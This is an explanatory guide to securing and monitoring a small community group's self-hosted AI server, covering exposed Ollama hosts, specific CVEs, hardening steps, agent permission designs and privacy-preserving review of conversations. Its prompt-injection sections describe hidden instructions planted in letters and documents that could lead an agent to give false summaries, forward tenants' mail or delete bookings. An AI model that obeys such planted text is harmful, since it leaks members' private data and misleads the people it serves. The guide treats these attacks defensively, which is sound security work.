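While an AI server is running for its members, it is also available to any stranger who can reach it. If the model has tools, a stranger may be able to misdirect it without connecting to the server, by putting a sentence in an email that the model reads. The stewards of the hypothetical tenants' association therefore have to keep strangers off the machine and limit what the model can do when hostile text gets through.

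### What a scan of the internet found

SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, and Censys, a company that maps the internet by scanning it, spent 293 days looking for Ollama servers that answer anyone who connects. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, published in early 2026, reports 175,108 such hosts in 130 countries. Of these, 36 per cent appeared only once, but a core of about 23,000 appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for nearly 76 per cent of the 7.23 million observations. About 5,000 capable servers were up 87 per cent of the time on average, similar to the average Mastodon server, so an intruder could use them fairly dependably.

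Changing the address Ollama listens on can expose a server. By default the address is 127.0.0.1, which only programs on the same machine can connect to. A steward might change it to 0.0.0.0 so that a chat page on another computer can use the model. Ollama then accepts connections from every network the machine is on, and Ollama itself doesn't require a password. An office router usually blocks connections from the internet until somebody adds a rule to let them in, but a rented machine may have no router in front of it.

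A stranger who finds the server can use it to write spam or phishing messages while the owner pays for the electricity. A 300-watt card kept busy all month would use 216 kilowatt-hours, which would cost about $65 at 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. Members would also wait longer for their answers. SentinelLABS considers servers with tools a more serious risk, because an intruder might use them to fetch private documents or to send hostile traffic that seems to come from an ordinary household.

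Over 48 per cent of the hosts advertised that they could use tools. SentinelLABS takes this as a sign of systems connected to other software. Some of them surely are, but the scan doesn't show how many, because a server can report that its model supports tools even if nobody has connected any.

The scan has other limits too:

- It doesn't identify community groups, so nobody knows how many of the hosts belong to one.
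- It counts only exposed servers. Without a count of the properly closed ones, it can't show what share of stewards make this mistake.
- It adds up hosts over 293 days, so fewer were open on any one day. Home internet addresses also change, and one machine may have appeared as several hosts.
- The share in homes depends on the classification. Networks that include home internet providers account for 56 per cent of hosts under one method, while another puts 32 per cent in a telecom and residential group and another 32 per cent with the largest cloud companies.

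### Many owners, few models

SentinelLABS uses the term "governance inversion" for its broader finding that responsibility is spread across thousands of homes and server cupboards, while dependence is concentrated on a handful of models from a few developers. The Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 families ranked first, second and third by every count the researchers used, and the Q4_K_M compression format appeared on 48 per cent of hosts. If a downloaded model needs fixing, thousands of owners each have to act, and many don't know they need to. SentinelLABS worries that one flaw in a popular model or format could affect a large part of these servers at once.

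The association would fit this pattern, since it would probably start with a popular model in Q4_K_M. But SentinelLABS doesn't report an actual flaw in that format, so this part of the argument is hypothetical. Common software also has an advantage, because more people look for its faults and a published warning is more likely to apply to the association's server. A steward who chose an obscure program to avoid this risk might never hear about its faults.

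Responsibility is harder to address. SentinelLABS couldn't classify the networks of 16 to 19 per cent of the hosts, depending on the method, and a researcher would often have no way to warn the owners. The association can at least put a contact address for security problems on its log-in page and make sure somebody reads the mail.

### Two flaws in common software

One mistake in Ollama can affect many owners, as with the fault that the security company Cyera discovered and named "Bleeding Llama". A GGUF model file includes a figure for how much data it contains. Older versions of Ollama didn't check that figure properly, so a malformed file could make the server read past the end of the data into neighbouring memory. According to *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, an attacker could obtain access keys, system prompts and the conversations of other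 people using the server at the time. On the association's machine, those conversations might include a tenant's message about her rent arrears.

The attacker didn't need to log in. GitLab's *CVE-2026-7482* rates the flaw's severity at 9.1 out of 10 and lists every version before 0.17.1 as affected. OSV's *GO-2026-5748* (2026), an entry in another public database, mentions only a possible crash, so a steward who read nothing else might have put off the update. The number of servers at risk is also uncertain. Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-7482 in Ollama Exposes 300,000 AI Servers to Memory Leaks* (2026) puts it at more than 300,000, well above SentinelLABS's total.

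Open WebUI, a chat page that many groups put in front of Ollama, had a different fault. Its Direct Connections feature lets people add an outside model server. According to MITRE's official record, *CVE-2025-64496* (2025), a malicious server could run code in a member's browser and steal her log-in token, a string the browser keeps so that she doesn't have to retype her password. Anyone who has the token can use her account. By also using the Functions feature, the attacker could run code on the group's server.

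The feature is off by default, and an attacker would have to persuade an administrator to turn it on and a member to add the malicious address. Kodem Security's *CVE-2025-64496* gives the example of an offer to try GPT-4 for free. Version 0.6.35 fixed the flaw. Kodem Security lists the last affected version as 0.6.34, while GitLab's *CVE-2025-64496* (2025) lists it as 0.6.33. SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-64496* also advises administrators to remove connections they don't trust and renew everyone's log-in tokens, because a token stolen before the update might still work.

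Leaving Ollama on its default address would have kept strangers on the internet from exploiting the memory leak. A log-in page wouldn't have stopped the attack on Open WebUI, because that attack works through a member who has already logged in. The association needs several protections because each one misses something.

### Closing the server, in order

The stewards can begin with the steps that remove the most risk for the least work.

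1. Bind the inference server to 127.0.0.1 and run the chat page on the same machine. Strangers then can't reach Ollama directly, and a scan like SentinelLABS's won't find it. To check, a steward can switch her phone to mobile data and try the office's internet address with Ollama's port number, 11434. She should get no reply.
2. Put a log-in in front of the chat page, because anyone who finds an open page can use the model through it. Each member should have her own account, so that a steward can block one stolen password without locking out the other 399 people. The stewards should turn off open sign-up and use a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, for their own accounts.
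3. Put the server on a private network, which only devices with a key can join. Strangers then can't see the log-in page, so they can't exploit a fault in it.
4. Give the chat page, the inference server and each steward a separate account on the machine. Someone who breaks into the chat page can then read only the files that the chat page can read. Separate accounts also show which steward made a change.
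5. Block outgoing connections except the few the system needs, such as those for updates, certificates and backups. An intruder will then find it harder to send stolen data out or attack other computers from the office. The block can also keep a steward from using Ollama's cloud mode by accident.
6. Name one person who installs updates, name a deputy, and give them a deadline. The other steps reduce the number of people who can exploit a flaw, but only an update removes it.

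The private network is the hardest step for members. If one in ten of the 400 needs half an hour of help to install it, the stewards will spend 20 hours helping, or two and a half weeks of their combined time. Some tenants may stop using the service. The association could reasonably require the private network for administration only and leave the members' chat page behind an ordinary log-in. But then any stranger could try to exploit a fault in the chat page, so prompt updates would matter more.

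Blocking outgoing connections also stops web search, and a certificate may fail to renew if the steward forgets to allow the connection it needs. Data can still leave through the chat page, which has to send answers to whoever has logged in, including a thief with a stolen password.

### How fast to install a fix

The stewards turned off automatic updates for the model and the inference server because any change can alter the answers, but this also delays security fixes. They can leave automatic security updates on for the operating system because these rarely affect what the model writes. For Ollama and the graphics driver, they can install security fixes by hand and then repeat the 60-question sample from the acceptance test, which takes two hours to mark.

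If the new version fails the sample, the association should close the service, or at least cut off access from outside the office, until somebody finds a version that is both safe and accurate. The usual advice would be to go back to the old version, but that would also bring back the flaw.

The delay depends mainly on how often someone looks for warnings. If a steward checks every T days and installs a fix D days after she finds it, the server stays vulnerable after the fix appears for

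T ÷ 2 + D days on average, and T + D days at most.

If the steward checks for updates monthly and needs two days to install one, she finishes installing it an average of 17 days after its release, and 32 days at most. Checking weekly reduces these delays to 5.5 and 9 days. If she subscribes to the project's release notices by email and reads them daily, the average is 2.5 days. This takes almost no effort, and it would shorten the delay more than halving the installation time would.

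Official vulnerability lists can be slow. MITRE's *Ollama heap out-of-bounds read in GGUF tensor parsing leaks server process memory* (2026) gives 25 February 2026 as the date the flaw became public, but the record appeared only on 4 May, 68 days later. Daily Security Review dates Cyera's disclosure to 10 May. Whichever date is right, a steward shouldn't rely on official lists alone.

The association might allow two days to fix a flaw that attackers can exploit without logging in, and two weeks to fix any other. If neither steward can meet the two-day deadline, the chair should have authority to unplug the server's network cable. This precaution makes sense even for a small group, because attackers who search the whole internet, as in the campaign that Amazon described, can find its server without singling it out.

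### How a wrong text becomes a wrong act

Closing the server to outsiders keeps them from prompting the model directly, but members and agents still bring in text that outsiders wrote. For example, a tenant might paste in a letter from her landlord, or an agent might open the association's mail. Prompt injection occurs when such text contains an instruction and the model follows it.

This is possible because the inference server joins the system prompt, the member's question and any documents into one sequence of tokens. Markers show where each part begins, but the model has learned to treat the parts differently only from examples. No separate mechanism makes it ignore an instruction in a document. The instruction can also be inside an image if the model can read images, as 22 per cent of the hosts in SentinelLABS's scan could.

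Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explains why tools matter with the example of an expense receipt, which Claude can read without tools but can't file. Tools also increase the harm a model can do. Suppose a letter to the association contains a line in white text telling any AI that reads it to say no reply is needed. A model without tools may write a false summary that causes a tenant to miss a deadline, but she still has the letter and can read it herself. If the model can search the mailbox and send mail, a similar line could make it forward other tenants' letters to a stranger before anyone notices.

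MLOps Community describes an attack in which planted text sits in a document until a user asks the assistant a routine question. The assistant then retrieves the text and acts on it as though the user had written it. A steward can't protect members from this by warning them not to click on strange links, because the member may do nothing unusual.

An attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, reads text from people the group doesn't trust, and can communicate with the outside world. The software developer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three blocks the theft, so the stewards can apply this rule without knowing how each attack works. The table shows what the rule would mean for some of the association's possible uses.

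| Task | Private data | Text from outsiders | A way to send data out | What to allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering from leaflets that a steward has checked | The member's question | No | No | Yes |
| Booking the association's own meeting room | Very little | No | No | Yes |
| Summarising incoming mail | Yes | Yes | No, if the summary page can't load outside images or links | Yes, without a tool for sending |
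| Searching the web during a chat about arrears | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the search terms | No |
| Replying to the landlord | Yes | Yes | Yes | Drafts only |

Web search is an easily overlooked way to leak data, because the search terms leave the server. Text on a page the agent reads could lead it to put a tenant's name in its next search. A chat page can also leak data when it loads an image from an outside address, because the request can carry text to whoever owns that address.

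The rule deals with theft and doesn't cover every harmful act. An agent that sees only the meeting-room calendar can't reveal much, but it can still delete every booking. The stewards also need to ask whether someone could undo the agent's action, as they did when sorting the uses into tiers.

A filter that looks for injected instructions is a weaker protection than taking a permission away. Suppose that a filter catches 95 per cent of hostile messages, and that each message has an independent chance of getting through. If an attacker sends 20, the chance that at least one gets past the filter is

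1 − 0.95^20 = 64 per cent.

An attacker can easily send 20 emails, but an agent with no tool for sending mail can't forward a letter, no matter how many hostile messages it receives.

### The Inference Cooperative's rules for its agents

The Inference Cooperative, the member-governed service on rented computing, has published unusually detailed rules for the four agents that help run it. Each agent has a defined job.

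| Agent | Job | Who may instruct it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferencebot | Monitoring, membership administration, documents and backups | The general manager and one other named account | Holds the main administrative keys, but doesn't have full control of the machine |
| infrastructure-bot | Diagnoses faults and drafts repair steps | Any co-op member in its chat room | Can't run commands or open files |
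| socialbot | Drafts and publishes posts on the social network Bluesky | The general manager and Inferencebot | Can publish only after the general manager approves that exact draft |
| designbot | Makes diagrams and edits documentation | The general manager and the design group's steward | Can run commands, but in the co-op's code store can change only the documentation |

In general, agents that more people can instruct are allowed to do less. Any member can question infrastructure-bot, so it can only read and answer. Inferencebot has far more power, so it takes instructions from only two accounts and answers only in the general manager's own room. The software drops messages from anywhere else before the agent reads them. This keeps out much hostile text, but the agent can still encounter it in the documents and web pages it opens for its work.

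Each agent has its own account on the machine and its own access key. Only Inferencebot, which administers the other agents, can open another agent's files. The gateway program enforces each agent's list of permitted models and its spending cap. The cap for each of the three smaller agents is 5 dollars every 30 days, so even if all three went wrong together, they could spend at most 15 dollars on models in that time. Instructions in a prompt couldn't guarantee this limit, because hostile text might cause an agent to ignore them.

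The server has three levels of permissions. A person holds root access, which gives complete control of the machine, and logs in with a cryptographic key rather than a password. Inferencebot, the agent at the second level, can enter the other agents' accounts and start backups, but it can't install software, create users or change system settings. The other three agents are at the lowest level and can't raise their own permissions. If an attacker takes over an agent, a person still controls the machine and can shut the agent out.

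Some actions, such as publishing a post, always need human approval. The general manager approves a post by adding a thumbs-up to its draft in the chat room. The approval applies only to that exact draft, so the agent can't use it to publish a different text.

The co-op also has a rule that agents treat content as data and never as instructions. This is the right aim, but no current model follows such a rule reliably, and prompt injection exploits that failure. The separate accounts and withheld permissions limit the damage when this happens, so a group that copied only this rule would have little protection.

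Inferencebot is probably the weakest point in the design, because it holds the master key for the gateway and administrative keys for the chat server and the code store. Some of these keys may open the systems that hold members' data, although the co-op says that someone who broke into the agents' machine would find keys rather than member data, because members' records are on a different server. In its rules, the co-op accepts part of this risk, stating that a compromised agent could reach the bot accounts and much of the co-op's administration.

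These rules are the co-op's description of its own young system, so they show what it intends but not whether the limits work. The co-op rents its computing, but a group can set up separate accounts and keys in much the same way on a machine it owns. The association's main change would be to leave out an agent as powerful as Inferencebot, because two volunteers would struggle to protect an agent that holds nearly all their keys.

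### When both stewards are asleep

Some of these rules work unattended, while others need someone to notice a problem and respond. The difference matters most for volunteers. The association's stewards can test each rule by asking whether it would still work if neither of them looked at the system for three days.

| Rule | What enforces it | What happens if nobody looks for three days |
|---|---|---|
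| Separate accounts and no root access | The operating system | The limit holds |
| Spending cap | The gateway | The agent stops when the money runs out |
| A person approves each letter | The mail program, if it requires approval | Letters wait, perhaps past a deadline |
| Content is data | The model, and not reliably | The agent may follow hostile text |
| Off switch | A person | The agent keeps running |

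Approval and the off switch both need a person. If the general manager of the Inference Cooperative goes on holiday, socialbot's posts wait for approval, but an agent continues what it was doing if nobody presses its off switch.

Suppose the association's two stewards each work one four-hour session a week, spaced evenly. If an agent starts misbehaving at a random moment, a steward will next sit down at the system after 38 hours on average. An agent that sends a letter every ten minutes could send about 228 in that time. With a cap of three letters a day, it could send only about five, even if the stewards noticed the problem no sooner.

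The stewards can also set the agent's access key to expire every Sunday unless one of them renews it, so that the agent stops if the group forgets about it. This is inconvenient when a steward is ill and misses a renewal, but it is safer than leaving a forgotten agent running. The stewards should still be able to switch the key off manually, and they should test that this works, because deleting an agent's chat account may not stop a job it has already started.

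Approval has a different weakness, which is that the person approving may not be paying much attention. The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that having an overseer doesn't make oversight reliable, and that long use of automation weakens the skills an overseer needs. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) also describes overseeing agents as "neither easy, nor natural", and says builders must design ways for people to do it. Neither work is about tenants' associations, but a volunteer who approves letters on her phone after a day's work seems at least as likely to miss something as a paid employee.

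Suppose an agent drafts 100 letters a month and four contain a serious mistake. A careful reader who catches nine in ten of these mistakes misses about two every five months. After several months of mostly good drafts, she may skim and catch only half, letting through two bad letters a month. Careful reading at five minutes a letter takes more than eight hours a month, about a quarter of the stewards' time. The stewards can reduce this reading by requiring approval only when a letter could affect someone's rights or money, and by using fixed templates for the rest, in which the agent fills in only a date and a room.

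Mondaq's opinion article *AI Agents Shouldn’t Go Where Humans Cannot See* argues that a human in the loop and an off switch no longer work for the most complex agents, which act faster than people can follow. But it describes agents that handle mailboxes and files as relatively harmless, since people can usually recover from their mistakes. That is too reassuring for an association whose mail includes eviction notices, because a tenant might lose her home if an agent deletes a message. Speed also matters less for the association, since even a slow agent can do a lot of damage between a Monday evening and a Thursday evening.

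The stewards can easily test how carefully they check drafts. Once a month, one of them adds a draft with an obvious mistake, such as the wrong tenant's name, to the real ones, after making sure that the system can't send it. If the other steward approves two of the first four test drafts, the association should stop counting her approval as a safeguard and take away the agent's permission to send that kind of letter.

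## Monitoring with few volunteers and private conversations

The hypothetical tenants' association's system gives 3,000 answers a month, and most go straight to the member who asked, without a steward seeing them. Many groups buy their own machine to get this privacy. But if the system gives tenants the wrong notice period, the error appears only in those conversations, so a group that reads none of them may never find out.

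### Keeping nothing or reading some

Text that nobody stored can't leak. The intruder at the hosted provider Together, for example, could download old prompts only because the company had stored samples. Reading conversations is also more intrusive in a small group than at a large provider. The steward may live on the same staircase as a tenant who writes about being behind with her rent, and deleting her name won't hide who she is if she also mentions the burst pipe in her flat. Monitoring also can't help members who stop asking about sensitive subjects. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) warns that people may stop asking about subjects such as domestic violence or immigration if they fear that their questions will turn up in published statistics.

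However, members often can't tell when an answer is wrong, and no company is checking for mistakes. The acceptance test covers only questions that somebody thought of in advance. If the system gets a new benefit rule wrong and the group keeps no record of conversations, the mistake can continue until a member loses money and works out why.

A group that advises people without immigration papers should probably keep no record of conversations, because a leaked conversation could do more damage than a wrong answer. The tenants' association has less reason to be so strict. Its members' conversations are already not completely private because, under its safety case, an adviser reads about 200 urgent answers a month before members see them. The association should tell members this before they type anything.

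### Arrangements between the two

Companies that sell access to models already use several intermediate arrangements, though outsiders can't easily check whether they follow their own policies. The lightest is to keep counts but not the content of conversations. DeepInfra says it generally logs only details such as a request's ID, cost and sampling settings, but reserves the right to inspect a small portion of requests for debugging or security. A steward can use counts to notice that the system is slow, but not that its answers are wrong.

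A group can also delete records quickly. Hugging Face's *Security & Compliance* promises to keep debugging logs for at most 30 days, without user data. A group that stores conversations can set a similar limit, but members may take longer than that to report a mistake. If a tenant learns at a hearing six weeks later that her date was wrong, the group will already have deleted the conversation.

A group can also ask members for consent to store their conversations. Zed, which makes a code editor, promises in *AI Privacy* to keep AI data only when a user explicitly shares feedback. OpenRouter gives customers a 1 per cent discount if they let it use their prompts and answers. A tenants' association should avoid discounts, because the poorest members would have the most reason to give up their privacy. Consent also makes the stored conversations less representative. Suppose 60 per cent of conversations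 come from members who agree. If the system gets 1 per cent of those wrong and 4 per cent of the rest, which tend to be about more sensitive matters, the stewards will measure an error rate of 1 per cent when the true rate is 2.2 per cent.

Conversations can be labelled automatically without storing their text. According to DigitalOcean, a cloud company that resells Anthropic's models, Anthropic's zero-retention policy means that it normally deletes prompts and outputs after generation, but it may run classifiers on them to detect misuse. The association's guard model could likewise check conversations and save only a label and a time. A steward would then know that something had gone wrong in 13 conversations last month, but not what. The label is more useful if it also makes the chat page immediately show the adviser's phone number and ask whether the member wants to share the conversation.

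If the group does store text, it can require two people to open it, such as a steward and the chair, each holding one key. This stops one curious volunteer, but a steward with full control of the machine could still change the software to copy messages before it encrypts them. A record of every access helps too. Huynh and Moreau (2023), in *Why Are Conversational Assistants Still Black Boxes?*, added one to the open-source voice assistant Mycroft and concluded that existing technology was enough. The association's server could email each entry to a committee member who isn't a steward, since a steward could edit a list kept on the server.

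The association might reasonably keep counts for all members, conversations flagged by the guard for seven days, and other text for 30 days if the member agrees. OpenRouter similarly stores nothing by default except content that its screening flags as possible child abuse material. Whichever rule the association chooses, a steward has to search for forgotten copies. Chat pages usually save past conversations for members to return to, and the gateway's log or an old backup may hold the same text.

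### Four sources of information

The stewards have four ways to learn how the system is doing.

| Source | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Machine measurements, such as load, errors and response time | Outages, full memory, a member's runaway script | A fluent wrong answer, which takes no longer to write than a right one |
| The acceptance test, repeated on a schedule | A changed model, setting or leaflet | Questions nobody included, and rules that changed after somebody wrote the expected answers |
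| Guard-model flags | Violent or otherwise harmful text | A wrong date in a polite answer |
| Members' reports | Mistakes with visible consequences, including ones no test anticipated | Mistakes that the member never discovers |

A server that is down can't send a warning, so another computer has to check it, perhaps one at the chair's home that requests the log-in page every five minutes. Volunteers can sometimes spot signs of bad answers from measurements, without reading any conversations. For example, if 2 per cent of answers normally stop at the length limit and this week 30 per cent do, somebody has probably changed a setting.

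The repeated test doesn't require anyone to read a member's conversation, so it suits a group that keeps no record of conversations. Suppose a steward tests a different 60 of the 300 ordinary questions each month and investigates if four or more answers are wrong. If the error rate is still 2 per cent, she will investigate needlessly about one month in 30. If it has risen to 10 per cent, she has an 86 per cent chance of noticing that month. But if it has risen only to 4 per cent, the level at which the association would withdraw its safety case, her chance is 22 per cent, and she may take months to notice.

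### What to record about each answer

When a member reports a mistake, the stewards need to know what produced it. Some of this information comes with the answer. CSCS, the Swiss national supercomputing centre, shows a sample reply from the inference server vLLM that includes the server's version, the reason the answer ended, and the number of tokens in the question and in the answer. The gateway can save these details and discard the text.

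| What to record | Invented example | Fault it helps to trace |
|---|---|---|
| Answer code and time | K7M2, 14 May, 10:20 | Links a member's report to the record |
| Model file, checksum and server version | Q4_K_M file, installed 1 March | A bad update or a changed file |
| Settings and system-prompt version | Temperature 0.2, prompt version 6 | A change that somebody forgot to test |
| Documents used, with their dates | Notice-period leaflet, 3 March 2024 | An outdated rule |
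| Tool calls and results | Calendar, room booked | An action based on a wrong answer |
| Token counts and reason for ending | 3,100 in, 400 out, length limit | Lost text or an unfinished answer |
| Guard label | None | A missed or mistaken flag |

Suppose a tenant reports that the system gave her notice period as 14 days instead of 28. If the record contains an old leaflet, the stewards should replace the leaflet and search for other answers that used it. If the record contains no leaflet, the model answered from its training. If it contains the right leaflet, the model may have misread it, or the server may have cut off its text to fit a long conversation into memory.

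These records are less sensitive than conversations, but they can still expose a member. Anyone who saw that one account had used the arrears leaflet every night for a week could guess that its owner was in arrears. The association can therefore store each record with an answer code but no name, and print the code under the answer. Only the member can then link herself to the record, by quoting the code. The software still needs account names to enforce usage caps, but it can keep the usage counts separately and delete them each month.

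Belshaw's *An AI (compute) cooperative* describes a different approach at co/core, a member-owned network whose open standard produces a signed, public account of what happened after each request. Graze wants this record of who did what work and for whom to be impossible to turn off quietly. That makes sense when people earn credit for the use of their machines, but stewards should be able to delete records of tenants' questions, perhaps after a year.

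Ready-made monitoring tools can expose private conversations. Grafana's *Data handling and privacy* describes a tool that stores whatever the group's software sends to it, including conversation IDs and the name of the model's provider. A group that hosts the tool itself controls storage and deletion. But Grafana warns that if the group turns on automatic scoring by a language model, the tool sends messages, prompts and tool calls to that model's provider. The association should either run the scoring model on its own machine or leave automatic scoring off.

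### Alerts, samples and the volunteers' hours

A filter reduces the number of conversations that people have to read, but it can still create more work than two volunteers can manage. Suppose that 15 of the association's 3,000 monthly conversations need a person's attention, for example because a member described a threat of violence. These are separate from the 60 wrong answers, most of which a filter for harmful text can't recognise. If the filter catches 90 per cent of the 15 and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others, it produces

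15 × 0.90 = 13.5 true alerts and

2,985 × 0.05 = 149 false ones.

Reading every alert, at three minutes each, takes about 8 of the stewards' 35 hours a month, and only one alert in 12 is real. The false alerts also reduce privacy, because each one gives a volunteer a reason to read a harmless conversation.

The filter may perform worse on a tenants' association's conversations than its published scores suggest. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) examined the safety classifiers that Anthropic runs on its chat service and found that they often flagged harmless requests for help with CVs, perhaps because CVs contain so many personal details. Letters to landlords are also full of names and addresses, so they might be wrongly flagged for the same reason. The same classifiers flagged only 31 per cent of one group of conversations about unrestricted role-play with sensitive themes.

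A stricter threshold for flagging usually misses more real problems but reduces the time spent on false alerts. If it catches 80 per cent of real problems and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else, the stewards get 12 true alerts and 30 false ones a month. Compared with the looser threshold, they lose one or two true alerts a month and save about six hours.

Reading conversations at random is less efficient than filtering for finding rare problems, but it doesn't depend on what the filter can recognise. If a fault occurs in 1 per cent of conversations, a random sample of 100 has a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^100) of containing at least one case. The table compares the sample with both filter settings.

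| Method | Conversations read | Of the 15 that need attention, number found | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter that catches 90 per cent, with 5 per cent false flags | 163 | 13.5 | 8 |
| Filter that catches 80 per cent, with 1 per cent false flags | 42 | 12 | 2 |
| Random sample | 100 | 0.5 | 5 |

The sample looks poor because the table counts only the kind of problem the filter was built to find. With a 2 per cent error rate, the sample should also contain two wrong answers on average, and it has an 87 per cent chance of containing at least one. It can also turn up faults nobody had thought to look for. Even so, a month in which the stewards find nothing wrong is weak evidence that the system is working well, because by the rule of three, up to 3 per cent of conversations, or 90 a month, could still be faulty.

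*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated a similar combination for the American food-assistance programme. It counted how many jurisdictions would meet a target for payment errors if they reviewed only the cases an AI flagged, and how many would if they also carried out ordinary checks. When the AI flagged 60 per cent of the errors it could in principle detect, 17 jurisdictions met the target by reviewing flags alone and 25 by doing both. Even when the AI flagged all of those errors, only 21 met the target by reviewing flags alone. Ordinary checks helped because they could find errors in cases the AI had passed. But the simulation assumed that four in five flags were real, so the association would have to read far more flags for each real one.

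### How well people notice a model's mistakes

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 74 per cent of which relied mainly on human evaluation. It also cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's. For a group with 3,000 conversations a month, that difference would mean reading 288 more, or 14 hours of extra work. A group therefore can't judge how much reviewing a model will need from its accuracy score alone.

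Reviewers may also defer to the AI's output, a tendency called automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they thought came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. These results show that expertise offers only partial protection, but they don't predict how many mistakes a volunteer would miss, because the system was simulated and wrong unusually often.

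The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They corrected wrong suggestions less often when a correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. A volunteer who helped build the system and is reading her thirtieth conversation of the evening seems likely to view AI favourably and to avoid extra work.

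*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found this bias and four that didn't. In all four, experts did tasks from their own field, while several of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the result. If it can, the association should therefore ask someone who knows tenancy law to read the sample, even if that person has never worked on the server.

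The way stewards present the work can also make reviewers more careful. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research on two kinds of mistake: following wrong advice, and missing a problem because the automated aid didn't flag it. It notes that false alarms often lead people to stop using an aid, which is a danger when 11 in 12 alerts are false. People rely on the machine less if they decide before they see its recommendation, so a reviewer can read the question and the source passage, write down the answer she expects, and only then open the system's reply. The stewards can also mix flagged and unflagged conversations and hide the guard's labels.

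Planted mistakes can show how much reviewers miss, as with the agent's letters. Suppose that over six months the reviewers read 600 real conversations and find eight wrong answers, an apparent error rate of 1.3 per cent. They also find 12 of 18 planted mistakes, or two-thirds. If real mistakes are about as hard to spot as planted ones, the true number of wrong answers is 8 ÷ (2/3) = 12, and the error rate is 2 per cent. Planted mistakes are often easier to spot than real ones, so even the corrected rate may be too low.

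A second language model could read some of the conversations overnight and store only its verdicts. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* found that such a judge came close to doctors' assessments of answers to patients' questions about surgery, but only for one task and one way of scoring. It also warns that judges may give higher scores to text like their own, and that two models may make the same mistake. If the association's judge and its main model were both trained on the same out-of-date tenancy law, the judge would approve the wrong notice period every time.

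### How often members report mistakes

Little direct evidence seems to exist on how often people report a chatbot's wrong answers. Hospitals offer a rough comparison, because investigators have counted harmful events there independently of staff reports. According to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025), US government investigators found 299 such events among 770 patients discharged in October 2018. They surveyed hospitals about 266 of the events and learned that 49 per cent of those had never entered the hospitals' reporting or surveillance systems.

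The most common problem may be that people don't recognise harm when they see it. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half Of Patient Harm Events Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, from Open Minds, reports that in 46 per cent of the missed events, staff didn't think the patient had been harmed. An earlier investigation, HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, found that incident reports alone captured only 14 per cent of events. The later figure of about half also counts other kinds of surveillance, so it may be higher partly because hospitals looked for harm as well as waiting for reports.

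If tenants reported the association's six mistaken actions a month as reliably as hospitals captured harm in the later study, the stewards would hear about three. At the earlier study's rate, they would hear about fewer than one. Tenants will probably do worse than hospital staff, who have training and can observe the patient. The stewards can make reporting easier by putting a button beside each answer, providing a phone number, keeping paper slips at the office, and accepting reports of near misses as well as harm.

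### Summaries that don't expose individuals

A group may want to know what members use the system for without reading what they wrote. Anthropic built a tool called Clio for this purpose. One model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details, and a program groups similar summaries. Clio discards groups that contain too few conversations or accounts, and another model describes those that remain. A last check removes any description that still contains private information. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no private data in the final groups.

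Clio can't do all the stewards' monitoring, because it finds patterns across many conversations and misses a single serious case. When Anthropic uses Clio for safety, it drops the minimum group size and the final check, and a few authorised staff can trace results to accounts. So even a large provider with software built to protect privacy gives up some of its users' privacy when it looks for harm.

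The protections may also be weaker than they appear. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio that contained invented medical conversations. Knowing only a person's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the medical history from up to 65 per cent of the targeted conversations. The automated privacy check was unreliable. Anthropic, which now calls the system Anthropic Insights, reported that outside testers in a 2026 audit couldn't identify anyone. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit assumed a weaker attacker. Neighbours in a tenants' association often know much more about each other than age, gender and one symptom.

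The *CanaryBench* test used 3,000 artificial conversations, as many as the association has in a month. When the published summaries quoted examples, planted personal details leaked from 50 of the 52 groups that contained any. Mehta then published only groups of at least 25 conversations and removed text that matched known patterns, such as email addresses. This reduced measured leaks to zero and the number of published groups by 41 per cent. The result is limited evidence of privacy, because the patterns included the planted strings themselves. A phrase that could identify someone, such as "the tenant with the burst pipe", would match no pattern, and one member could write all 25 conversations in a group.

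Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee. It adds random noise so that including or removing one person's data changes the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. *Urania* (2025) applies this to summaries of chatbot use, with a guarantee that doesn't depend on how well the language model behaves. For a simple count, the standard method adds noise with a typical size of

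√2 × k ÷ ε,

where k is the largest number of conversations that one member can add to the count. With ε = 1 and one conversation each, the noise is about 1.4. If a member can add 20, it is about 28, which would swamp a monthly count of 40 eviction questions. Large providers can tolerate that much noise, but a group of 400 usually can't. The association should publish counts for a few broad topics, never quote members, and leave out any topic that only a handful of them asked about.

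### A weekly and monthly routine

The table assumes the stricter filter and spreads the random sample over the month, so that the stewards find a new fault sooner.

| When | Task | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | Look at outages, errors and response times | 10 minutes |
| Weekly | Read about 10 flagged conversations | 30 minutes |
| Weekly | Read 25 random conversations from members who agreed | 75 minutes |
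| Weekly | Answer members' reports | 15 minutes |
| Monthly | Run and mark 60 test questions | 2 hours |
| Monthly | Check that old text is gone, and who opened the rest | 30 minutes |
| Monthly | Write to members | 30 minutes |

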